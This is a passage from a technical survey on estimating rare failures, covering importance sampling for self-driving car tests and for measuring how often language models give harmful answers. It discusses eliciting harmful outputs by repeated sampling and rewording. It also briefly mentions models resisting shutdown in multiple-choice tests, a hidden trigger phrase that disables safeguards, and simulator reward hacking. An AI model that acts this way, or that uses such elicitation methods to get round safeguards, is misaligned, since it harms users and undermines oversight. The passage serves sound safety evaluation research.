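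In the running example, suppose the tester draws half of 100,000 tests from hard situations, which make up 0.1% of expected use. A failure in a hard situation gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a failure in an ordinary one gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failures per million | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Expected failures in 50,000 hard tests | 50 | 5 |
| Expected failures in 50,000 ordinary tests | 0.005 | 0.1 |
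| Typical estimate per million, if no ordinary test fails | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Typical estimate per million, if one ordinary test fails | 21 | 20 |

The method works well for A. About 50 of the 100,000 hard tests fail, and each failure has a weight of 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/100,000, or 1 per million, give or take 14%. The estimate usually leaves out A's ordinary failures, but these are only a tenth of the total. Only one run of 100,000 hard tests in 200 includes an ordinary failure, which would raise that run's estimate to about 21 per million.

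For B, the same test is badly misleading. About 95% of B's failures in use happen in ordinary situations, but there is a 90% chance that none of the 50,000 ordinary tests fails. When none does, the tester's estimate rests on about five hard failures and comes out at 0.1 per million, which is 20 times too low. In the other 10% of cases, at least one ordinary test fails and the estimate is at least nine times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate of 2.1 per million, as expected in theory, but almost no single test gives an estimate near it.

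A is nearly twice as safe as B, but the tester would typically report 1.0 ± 0.14 per million for A and 0.1 ± 0.04 for B, and conclude that B is ten times safer. The tester can't detect this mistake from the standard error computed in the usual way from the results.

Choosing a different share of hard situations barely helps for B. By the square-root rule, the best share is about 9% for A and 0.7% for B. Using that share cuts A's variance to about a ninth of what sampling from expected use would give, but cuts B's by less than 4%. B's ordinary failures are spread over 99.9% of expected use, so knowing only whether a situation is hard or ordinary is little help in finding them.

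If the tester knew that all of B's ordinary failures fell within a particular 1% of ordinary situations, they could measure B's failure rate to within 20% using about 500,000 well-chosen tests, instead of 46 million drawn from expected use. Most research on importance sampling is about how to get such knowledge without already having seen many failures.

### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* builds a proposal in rounds, starting from near misses. It requires a score that shows how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between two cars. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, describe the steps of each round:

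1. Draw a batch of situations from the current proposal, run the system in each, and compute the weights.
2. Rank the runs by score.
3. Keep a fixed share of the worst runs, such as a tenth, or all the failures if there are more of them than that.
4. Fit a new proposal to the runs kept, counting each in proportion to its weight.

The fit in the last step brings the proposal as close to the ideal one as the tester's chosen family of distributions allows. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is closely related to cross-entropy.

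As an invented example, let x be how sharply the car ahead brakes, measured in standard deviations from its average. In expected use, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0, called the nominal distribution. The tested car crashes if x exceeds 4, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. The tester changes only the mean of the nominal distribution.

With large batches, the worst tenth of runs in the first round have x above 1.28. Their average x is 1.76, which becomes the new mean. In the second round, the worst tenth lie above 3.04, and the weighted fit moves the mean to 3.32. A quarter of the runs in the third round are crashes, so the tester keeps all of these and moves the mean to 4.23. Under this final proposal, 59% of runs end in a crash, and about 430 runs are enough to estimate the crash probability to within 20% with 95% confidence, compared with 3 million when sampling from expected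 use.

The method can become slow or unstable in real situations, which have many more dimensions. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, point out that it wastes most of its runs by keeping only the worst. An improved version replaces the sharp cut-off with a smooth one, so that every run contributes to the fit. Gao and Karniadakis also add a heavy-tailed component to the proposal so that it keeps drawing situations far from those already found, and they reduce that component's share over successive rounds.

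### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation*, also called *multilevel splitting*, uses the same kind of score but needs no weights in its basic form. The tester breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. In the braking example, the probability that x exceeds 4 is

P(x > 1.28) · P(x > 2.33, given x > 1.28) · P(x > 3.09, given x > 2.33) · P(x > 3.72, given x > 3.09) · P(x > 4, given x > 3.72).

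The first four factors are each about 0.1 and the last is about 0.32, so the product is about 3 in 100,000. The tester doesn't need to know the thresholds in advance. After each batch, the tester sets the next threshold at the score that only the worst tenth of runs exceed.

The hard part is drawing situations that are already past a threshold. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, explain that the standard approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo. The tester takes the runs that passed the last threshold, changes each one slightly at random, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that keeps the situations in their natural proportions. The tester also rejects any change that takes a run back below the threshold.

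If the runs were independent, five batches of 1,000 would estimate the crash probability to within about 40%. But runs produced by small changes resemble one another, so the real error is larger. How much larger depends on how quickly the chain moves through the possible situations. When they wrote *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) knew of no proof that the method is efficient once this dependence is taken into account.

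### Learning from earlier versions of the system

Both methods need a score for near misses, because a tester who sees only whether the system failed cannot rank the runs that succeeded. Uesato and colleagues faced this problem in 2018 with two simulated agents. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. After 300,000 episodes of training, the typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes, so collecting a useful number of failures would have taken more episodes than training did.

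They solved this by using failures from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. The predictor only has to rank situations correctly. If it overestimates every failure probability by the same factor, the proposal doesn't change.

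To find a failure, they drew many starting situations from the nominal distribution, ran the agent only in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure probability, they drew situations from the nominal distribution, accepted each with probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and weighted the results to correct for this selection.

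| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing (median agent) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, with the predictor (median agent) | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
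| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

The predictor was far more useful for finding a failure than for estimating the failure rate. Finding a failure requires only one dangerous situation, while a good estimate requires tests in every kind of situation that contributes much to the failure rate.

The predictor also helped testers choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training. In a long random test, 36 never failed, so the tester had no basis for choosing between them. With the predictor, the tester could pick an agent more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would pick on average.

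This approach depends on the final agent failing in ways related to earlier agents' failures. A simpler method, replaying the situations in which the agent failed during training, missed the remaining failures of one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all of those situations but still failed in others. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it does not help when failures are too rare for random testing to find any.

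These were small agents in simple simulations. In real driving, danger also depends on what other vehicles do from one second to the next.

### Making traffic dangerous at selected moments

Long drives are a problem for importance sampling because a run's weight is the product of the likelihood ratios at every step. Suppose the proposal changes 200 steps only slightly, so that each ratio has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.05. If the steps are independent, the mean square of the product is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and a few runs would dominate the estimate. If the proposal changed only five steps, the mean square would be about 1.28.

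Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, therefore change very few steps. They first built simulated motorway traffic from recorded drives in Michigan. Every second, each vehicle changes lane to the left or right or picks one of 31 accelerations, choosing each option as often as human drivers did in similar positions.

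They then calculate a *criticality* for every possible manoeuvre by each vehicle near the tested car. Criticality is the natural probability of the manoeuvre multiplied by the chance that it will lead to a crash. The tester usually can't see inside the tested car's software, so the calculation uses a simpler driving model, the *surrogate*, in its place. They alter at most one vehicle at a time, the one with the highest total criticality, and only if that total exceeds a threshold. The others behave naturally.

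With probability ε, the altered vehicle chooses its manoeuvre naturally. Otherwise, it chooses each manoeuvre with probability proportional to its criticality. Suppose drivers in a given position cut in once in 10,000 seconds, cutting in is the only dangerous manoeuvre, and ε is 0.5. The vehicle will then cut in about half the time, which multiplies the weight of the run by about 0.0002. If it does anything else, the weight doubles. All the other vehicles choose naturally, so their probabilities cancel out of the ratio.

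Mixing in natural behaviour like this is called *defensive importance sampling*. It limits the damage if the surrogate is wrong, because no single choice can multiply the weight by more than 1/ε. In the experiments, only about 1.5% to 1.7% of manoeuvres near the tested car were altered, but they made one of the two tested cars crash in 4.6% of 400-metre test drives, nearly 300,000 times its crash rate in natural traffic. After weighting, the rates of five types of crash matched those in natural traffic to within the precision of the test.

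*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed ε with a neural network that learns when to be aggressive. Each crash incurs a penalty equal to the run's weight under the proposal being learned multiplied by its weight under the traffic used for training. On average, this penalty equals the sum in the variance formula, so minimising it also minimises the variance of the estimate.

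Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, made no progress on a related task of causing as many crashes as possible. Almost all of its training data came from moments when no crash was possible. *Dense* reinforcement learning removes these moments and joins the rest. On this task, it removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

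| Test | Drives needed in natural traffic | Drives needed in altered traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, rule-based car, 400 m | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 times |
| 2021, car trained by reinforcement learning, 400 m | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 times |
| 2023, two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 2023, three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
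| 2023, German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| 2023, real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |

The required precision was 30% in every row. In the test in the last row, a real Lincoln drove around an empty track while its software reacted to simulated traffic. A similar test on Mcity's urban track took 117 drives.

The evidence is stronger for some of these figures than for others. For the 400-metre drives in 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues also simulated 234 million drives in natural traffic and found the same crash rate. The real car's crash rate has no such check, because nobody could make 25 million drives on a test track. The researchers stopped the track test after 156 drives because the results looked precise, but as System B shows, an estimate can look precise and still be far too low.

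One of their own experiments points to the same danger. They changed the training so that the network collected its data from the traffic it was currently learning to control. The traffic caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Arief and colleagues prove that this kind of error can go unnoticed. In their theorem, a system fails at both ends of a normal distribution, and the proposal is centred on only one of them. The estimate settles on the probability of failure at that end alone, and the usual measure of its error is misleadingly small.

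The braking example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the tested car also tries to keep up when the car ahead speeds away, and leaves the road at the next bend if x is below −3. The gap between the cars does not reflect this danger, so the cross-entropy method still ends with a proposal centred on 4.23. The true failure probability is now about 138 per 100,000, but the tester will estimate 3 per 100,000, which is about 44 times too low. Under this proposal, a value of x below −3 comes up about once in 4 trillion runs and would have a weight of more than 2 billion.

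*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls the problem *under-coverage*.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with simulated overtaking in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They tested a car in traffic altered according to a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the car itself. The surrogate would have avoided crashing in some situations where the tested car crashed, so the method treated those situations as uncritical and left them at their low natural frequency. The estimated crash rate did not reach the true rate.

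Averaging three surrogates, with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles, fixed the problem for all three tested cars. It also made the method much less efficient. The method needed 27 to 36 times fewer drives than testing in natural traffic, compared with hundreds or thousands of times fewer in the earlier motorway tests. Adjusting the mixture to each car raised the reduction to between 43 and 46 times. The overtaking task differs from the motorway tests, so the surrogates may not explain the whole drop in efficiency. One of the three surrogates was identical to one of the tested cars, which made that case easier than a real one.

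Testers can recover some efficiency after the drives are over. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, take each weighted result and subtract a quantity that tends to rise and fall with it and has a known average. The difference varies less than the original result, and adding back the known average keeps the estimate unbiased. To keep the calculation manageable, they use only the critical moments of each drive and group drives by how many such moments they contain. The method reduced the number of drives needed by about another factor of ten.

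A proposal can also stop sampling failures that the tester has already seen. Helal and Elvira warn that this can happen when each round moves a single proposal towards the best sample so far, because the proposal can settle on one group of failures. They instead use several proposals at once and compute each weight from the whole mixture. This keeps more kinds of failure in the test, provided that at least one proposal starts near each kind.

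### What can be guaranteed

Recent work tries to replace the misleading standard error with a true upper bound. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of their tests from a risky region and the rest from the nominal distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

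P̂ + √(2V · ln(2/β)/n) + 7W · ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1)),

where V is the variance of the weighted results in the test.

For a simulated cruise control that failed in 0.85% of cases, the bound from their method approached the true rate much faster than the standard bound from unweighted tests. The gain was small for a simulated drone with a failure rate of about 1.37%, partly because the risky region did not include all the failures. After a million tests, their bound was 1.38% and the standard one was 1.43%.

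The bound is much less useful for very rare failures. In the test of 100,000 runs, half of them from hard situations, W is about 2. If no ordinary run fails, the formula gives an upper bound for B of about 172 failures per million with 95% confidence. That is a good reason not to trust the estimate of 0.1, but 100,000 failure-free runs from expected use would have given a bound of 30 per million.

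The tester can get a tighter bound than 172 from the ordinary runs alone. If 50,000 of them produce no failures, the zero-failure bound allows a rate of up to 60 per million. Either way, the remaining doubt is about ordinary situations, and more hard tests will not reduce it. To show by testing alone that B fails in fewer than 2 per million ordinary situations, the tester needs about 1.5 million ordinary runs without a failure, however the hard tests are chosen.

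A stronger guarantee requires an assumption about where failures can occur. Arief and colleagues assume that if a system fails in one situation, it also fails in every more extreme one. They can then train a classifier to mark out a region that contains all the failures, find the most likely points in each part of that region, and sample around all of those points. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability that is still valid if the classifier is poor, but too cautious. The assumption is reasonable for some physical systems but less safe for autopilots, given the inconsistent behaviour that Li and colleagues found.

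A proof can sometimes replace the assumption. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with proofs that a program is correct on most of its inputs. If the remaining inputs make up a share w of expected use, the tester samples only from those and needs w times as many runs. Showing a failure probability below one in a billion would normally take 3 billion runs without a failure. If a proof covered 99.9% of use, 3 million would be enough. Such a proof would also remove the doubt about B's ordinary situations, but nobody can yet produce one for large neural networks.

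### Errors in the nominal distribution and the simulator

The weights correct for the difference between q and p, so their accuracy depends on the tester's estimate of p. If hard situations make up 0.25% of use instead of the estimated 0.1%, the weights for hard failures are 2.5 times too small. The tester will still estimate about 1 failure per million for A, when the true rate is 2.6 and B is the safer system. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Once a better estimate of p is available, the tester can easily correct the error by reweighting the existing results.

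For traffic, p is much harder to check. Feng, Sun and colleagues call their estimates unbiased in the sense that the estimates agree on average with the simulated natural traffic, not with real roads. The 2021 simulation used only recordings from dry motorways in daylight, which contained about 14,000 lane changes. Feng and colleagues confirmed that it reproduced the usual speeds and gaps between vehicles, but crashes depend on much rarer behaviour. If no recorded driver made a certain manoeuvre in a certain position, the simulation gives it a probability of zero, and altering the traffic cannot add it. The 2023 work covers other vehicles and the shape of the road but leaves weather for future work.

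The simulator can also get F(x) wrong, as OpenAI's simulated environment did for calculator hacking. Importance sampling would have reproduced that error. It may also make such errors worse, because most of its runs are in extreme situations, where engineers have the least real data to check the simulator against. If the simulated brakes are too weak, a proposal trained to cause crashes will concentrate on the situations where that weakness matters.

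## Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model that fails once in a million conversations might fail every time on one query in a million, or one time in a million on every query. Both cases have the same failure probability, Σ p(x) · F(x), where p(x) is the probability of query x and F(x) is the chance that the model's answer to x is a failure. In the first case, p(x) is tiny and F(x) is 1 for the query that causes the failure. In the second, F(x) is tiny for every query.

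Suppose a model fails once per million answers, and a tester takes 1,000 queries from expected use and samples 1,000 answers to each. If failures come from unusual answers, this test has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If they come from one unusual query, the chance is only 0.1%, because the tester has tried only 1,000 queries. Deployment simulation samples one answer per conversation, so a tester who finds a failure can't tell whether that query always fails or almost never does.

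### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how a model will handle many thousands of queries from a test on a few hundred, even if the model never fails in the test. For each test query they measure the *elicitation probability*, F(x) in the notation used so far, which is the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query could easily get a hundred refusals in a row whether its elicitation probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, but at 1 in 1,000 it is much more likely to produce the behaviour if asked again.

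They forecast two main quantities for a deployment of n queries. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − F(x₁)) · (1 − F(x₂)) · ... · (1 − F(xₙ)).

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one leads to a failure.

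The two measures rank Systems A and B in opposite orders. Over a million uses, including about 1,000 hard situations, the worst-query risk is 1 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 10,000 for B, while the aggregate risk is 67% for A and 88% for B. A developer who fears that someone will find the worst query and repeat it should prefer B, while one who cares about the total number of failures should prefer A.

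### Extending a straight line

The worst query in a large deployment is usually worse than any in a small test, so the forecast has to go beyond the data. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k),

where c and k are constants. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. If the tester plots −log(−log Q(n)) against log n, the points lie on a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

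The idea comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three types as the number of draws grows, whatever distribution the draws came from. The straight line follows if that type is the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues justify assuming the Gumbel type by analogy. Taking the worst of more and more queries is a form of optimisation, and the errors of language models tend to fall along a similar line as developers put more optimisation into training. The analogy is a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that it works, so the case for the method depends on how well it predicts.

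In an invented example, a tester measures 1,000 queries. One in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 100 million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million. On a base-10 scale, −log Q falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. The tester assumes that it will keep falling by that factor:

| Share of queries that exceed the level | −log₁₀ Q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
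| 1 in 100 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

No query in the test came close to producing a failure, yet the forecast is that a million queries would include one that fails about once in 340 attempts. The forecast also depends heavily on the few queries that determine the line. If the second measurement had been about three times higher, at 1 in 316,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been about six times higher, at 1 in 400.

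### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude that does not refuse harmful requests write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They treated some of these queries as the test and others as the deployment. In most experiments, they chose one harmful sentence per topic and used the model's next-word probabilities to calculate how likely it was to answer with exactly that sentence. This takes little compute even when the probability is tiny, because it doesn't require sampling any answers.

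When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of tests, which used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk among 10,000 to 90,000, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% of those forecasts must therefore have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of these large errors probably matter little in practice, because the forecast and the true probability were both negligible. The average absolute error was below two percentage points.

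Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they give false assurance. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time and off by a factor of about 250 on average, evidently because the rarest queries don't follow the pattern of typical ones.

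The probability of one exact sentence is an imperfect measure of danger, because a model can word the same harmful information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 or more answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful information. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. When every test query had less than a 50% chance of a harmful answer but some later query had more, the forecast correctly predicted this 75% of the time. This experiment was easier in that the elicitation probabilities were much higher and the deployments had at most 10,000 queries.

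The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those a business might give to a sales or medical assistant, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each, including whether it would resist a temporary shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by five percentage points on average and were too low 24% of the time. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do as an agent.

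The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, including repeats, while popular services handle billions. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but they could not check this without generating billions of queries.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) study unusual answers by giving 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models with safety training. They first recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to every request with the usual randomness and had another model judge whether each answer was harmful.

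| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one answer per request, the last four models look almost equally safe, failing on between one and five of the 313 requests. With 10,000 answers per request, their failure counts differ widely. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie at one answer per request. With a small number of answers, Llama responds harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen, but beyond about 1,000 answers per request, Qwen responds harmfully to fewer.

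This reversal resembles the one between A and B, but it does not show that Qwen fails less often overall. A request adds one to the count whether it draws one harmful answer in 10,000 or 5,000. A model with a slight weakness on most requests could therefore do worse on this count than a model with a serious weakness on a few, yet produce fewer harmful answers in total. To compare total failures, the tester needs the elicitation probability of each request.

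### Sampling from a more failure-prone copy

Measuring an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per request. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling, applied to answers instead of situations. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model altered to give harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the copy and weight each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. Both models assign a probability to every word, so the tester can calculate this ratio exactly.

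Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer to some request 1 time in 10,000, the copy does so 20% of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. A sample of 500 answers from the copy will contain about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/2,000. Adding those weights and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones.

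In practice, the copy does not make all harmful answers more likely by the same factor. As the copy becomes more prone to failure, its harmful answers resemble the original's less and the weights vary more. Angell and colleagues use a version of the cross-entropy method to choose how far the copy should depart from the original, testing the options on a tenth of the requests.

Estimates from 1,000 answers per request from the copy mostly agreed with those from 10,000 answers from the original. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling to match its results. It also worked on ordinary but leading questions that invite a model to flatter the user or make things up, and it helped most when such answers were rare.

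These checks cover only elicitation probabilities of roughly 1 in 10,000 and above, the range that 10,000 plain samples can detect. Some of the method's estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and the experiments don't confirm them. The copy may also miss some kinds of harmful answer, in which case the estimate will usually be too low, as it was for System B. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on closed models. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason before they reply.

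### Small changes in wording

The elicitation probability of a request depends heavily on its exact wording. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

They confirmed the pattern by plain sampling. When they sampled 100 answers to each of 100 requests in the original wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests, Phi-4 to 5% and Qwen2.5-7B to 17%. With the worst rewording of each request, the shares were 61%, 31% and 64%. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from everyone who might ask for the same thing, so the tester needs to sample many answers to each of many wordings.

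Combining the two methods is an obvious next step, since better elicitation probabilities would improve the line that Jones and colleagues extend. Angell and colleagues began this work by using 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was easier than a real forecast because they split the rewordings at random, so most requests had versions in both groups, and because the second group was only about twice as large as the first.

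### Events as rare as one in a billion

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* applies the idea of a failure-prone copy to much rarer events. To build and adjust their copy, Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure, which are hard to find when the failure is very rare. Iterative unalignment needs only a signal that tends to rise as the model gets closer to the event.

Checking an estimated probability of one in a billion to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 100 billion answers. The paper's experiments therefore use events whose probability can be calculated another way, mostly whether a particular word appears in a continuation of "Once upon a time". At every step the model assigns a probability to that word, whether or not it uses it. Adding up these probabilities over a million ordinary stories gives a precise reference value even if the word never appears.

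The goal was to estimate probabilities to within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters. For the rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, plain sampling would need about 92 million continuations of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). The new method needed about 1,100. Training the copy takes far more compute than generating those continuations, but even with training included, plain sampling would need more than 800 times as much compute.

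The advantage shrank quickly for more complicated events. Compared with plain sampling, the method reduced compute by at most a factor of 35 when three given words had to appear in a fixed order, and by at most a factor of 11 when they could appear in any order. For the more common of these events, training the copy took more compute than it saved. An event that can happen in several ways is harder because the copy must make all of them more likely.

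Real harms are more like the complicated events. A model can give dangerous advice in countless wordings, and no single word identifies them all. A tester would also need a guiding signal for harm as good as the one for a chosen word, and the method's error grew when the signal did not match the event exactly. The results show that estimates of one-in-a-billion probabilities are possible for simple events on small models, but nobody has shown this for harmful acts by large models.

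The paper also tested a rival method by Dorman and colleagues, which uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, the technique behind subset simulation. Given somewhat more computation, this method never produced any of the three test words rarer than 1 in 100,000. Small random changes to a text rarely lead to a very unlikely word.

### Assuming that a share of users is hostile

The methods so far estimate how a model responds to given queries. A developer also has to know how often such queries arrive. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, make this explicit by supposing that a share η of users is hostile and the rest never cause a failure:

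P(fail) = η · P(fail, given an attack).

If 1 user in 1,000 is hostile and 10% of attacks succeed, the failure probability is 1 in 10,000. Wang and colleagues let the developer choose η, the share of users who are hostile, and do not estimate it. A developer who sets η at 1 in 1,000 when it is 1 in 100 will report a failure probability ten times too low, however well the rest of the method works.

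The formula can also rank two systems wrongly. If the hard situations that A and B face all come from hostile users, B looks ten times safer whatever the value of η, because the formula leaves out failures in ordinary use. Omitting them is reasonable for jailbreaks, which ordinary users seldom attempt, but not for invented facts or flattery.

To estimate the success rate of attacks, Wang and colleagues adapt subset simulation, which needs a score for near misses. Nobody has an obvious measure of how close a refusal came to being harmful. They take one from Llama Guard, a model that judges whether text is safe, by looking at where an answer falls in its internal representation. A high score is not quite the same as harm, so they correct for the difference using labelled examples:

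P(harmful) = P(high score) · (share of high-scoring answers that are harmful) / (share of harmful answers that score high).

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, with another language model making 20 successive attempts at each of about 2,000 tasks. The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. But the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the result shows agreement only within that margin. The test was also less demanding than it looks, because a tester with enough labelled attacks to work out the correction could instead count how many succeeded and multiply by η.

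Wang and colleagues prove that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, provided that the estimates at the intermediate steps are not too high on average. This limits false alarms. A limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability would be more useful, because developers need one to avoid false assurance, but the theorem does not provide it.

### When the assumptions fail

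Jones and colleagues draw the test and deployment queries from the same pool, so their error figures don't account for changes in what people ask. Wang and colleagues measured one such change. When they switched to a different style of attack but kept the old correction, their estimate was about 42% too low. New labelled examples reduced the error to 3%, but a developer can collect these only after the new attacks exist. The 42% error is small compared with the factor of ten that Jones and colleagues allow, but a switch between two published attack methods may be a mild example of the changes that follow a release.

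The forecast also assumes that elicitation probabilities rise smoothly from common queries to rare ones. In System A, they jump. A test of 900 situations from expected use has a 41% chance of including no hard ones. If it includes none, the ten highest elicitation probabilities are all 1 in 10 million, so the fitted line is flat and the tester forecasts a worst-query risk of 1 in 10 million for a deployment of 90,000. The true risk is 1 in 1,000, or 10,000 times higher. Real queries vary more gradually, and the plots of Jones and colleagues are often roughly straight. But a secret phrase that switches off a model's safeguards would produce such a jump, and queries without the phrase would not reveal it.

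Errors by the judge matter more as failures get rarer. If a judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, then 63% of requests would appear to draw a harmful answer within 10,000 samples, even if the model refused every time. The judge used by Angell and colleagues seems to be more accurate than that. Only 17.9% of requests drew a flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B, so if the judge errs equally often on every model's refusals, it wrongly flags at most about 1 in 50,000. False flags therefore cannot explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, but they could explain much of Olmo's figure. Wang and colleagues use Llama Guard both to compute the score and to decide which answers count as harmful, so any kind of harm it misses would affect both the estimate and the reference value.

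The least realistic assumption is that users do not adapt. Aggregate risk assumes that queries are drawn independently and each is answered once, but a user who gets a refusal can ask again. A user who repeats a hard query 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one failure from System A, compared with 10% from System B. Rewording the query can work much faster, as the jump from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B shows. Persistent users therefore shift the actual distribution of queries towards those with high elicitation probabilities.

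Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring elicitation probabilities on live traffic and update the forecast as the highest ones rise. This would detect gradual adaptation before the first failure, because a query can become more dangerous long before it draws a harmful answer. It would give little warning of a working attack that someone had developed elsewhere, such as on an open model.

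## Searching for failures

A tester who only wants to know how a system can fail can use falsification, the search for any situation that breaks the safety rule, without needing importance weights or failure rates. Falsification is an optimisation problem. The tester defines a score that falls as a run gets closer to failure, then looks for the situation with the lowest score. Importance sampling can better estimate how often the failure would occur in use.

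### A cost, a search and a stopping rule

To test whether a car avoids collisions, testers usually take the smallest gap between the vehicles as the cost. Corso and colleagues also describe a more general cost called *robustness*, which works for any safety rule written in a suitable formal logic. For the rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, it is

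robustness = the minimum over time of max(h − 500, v − 100),

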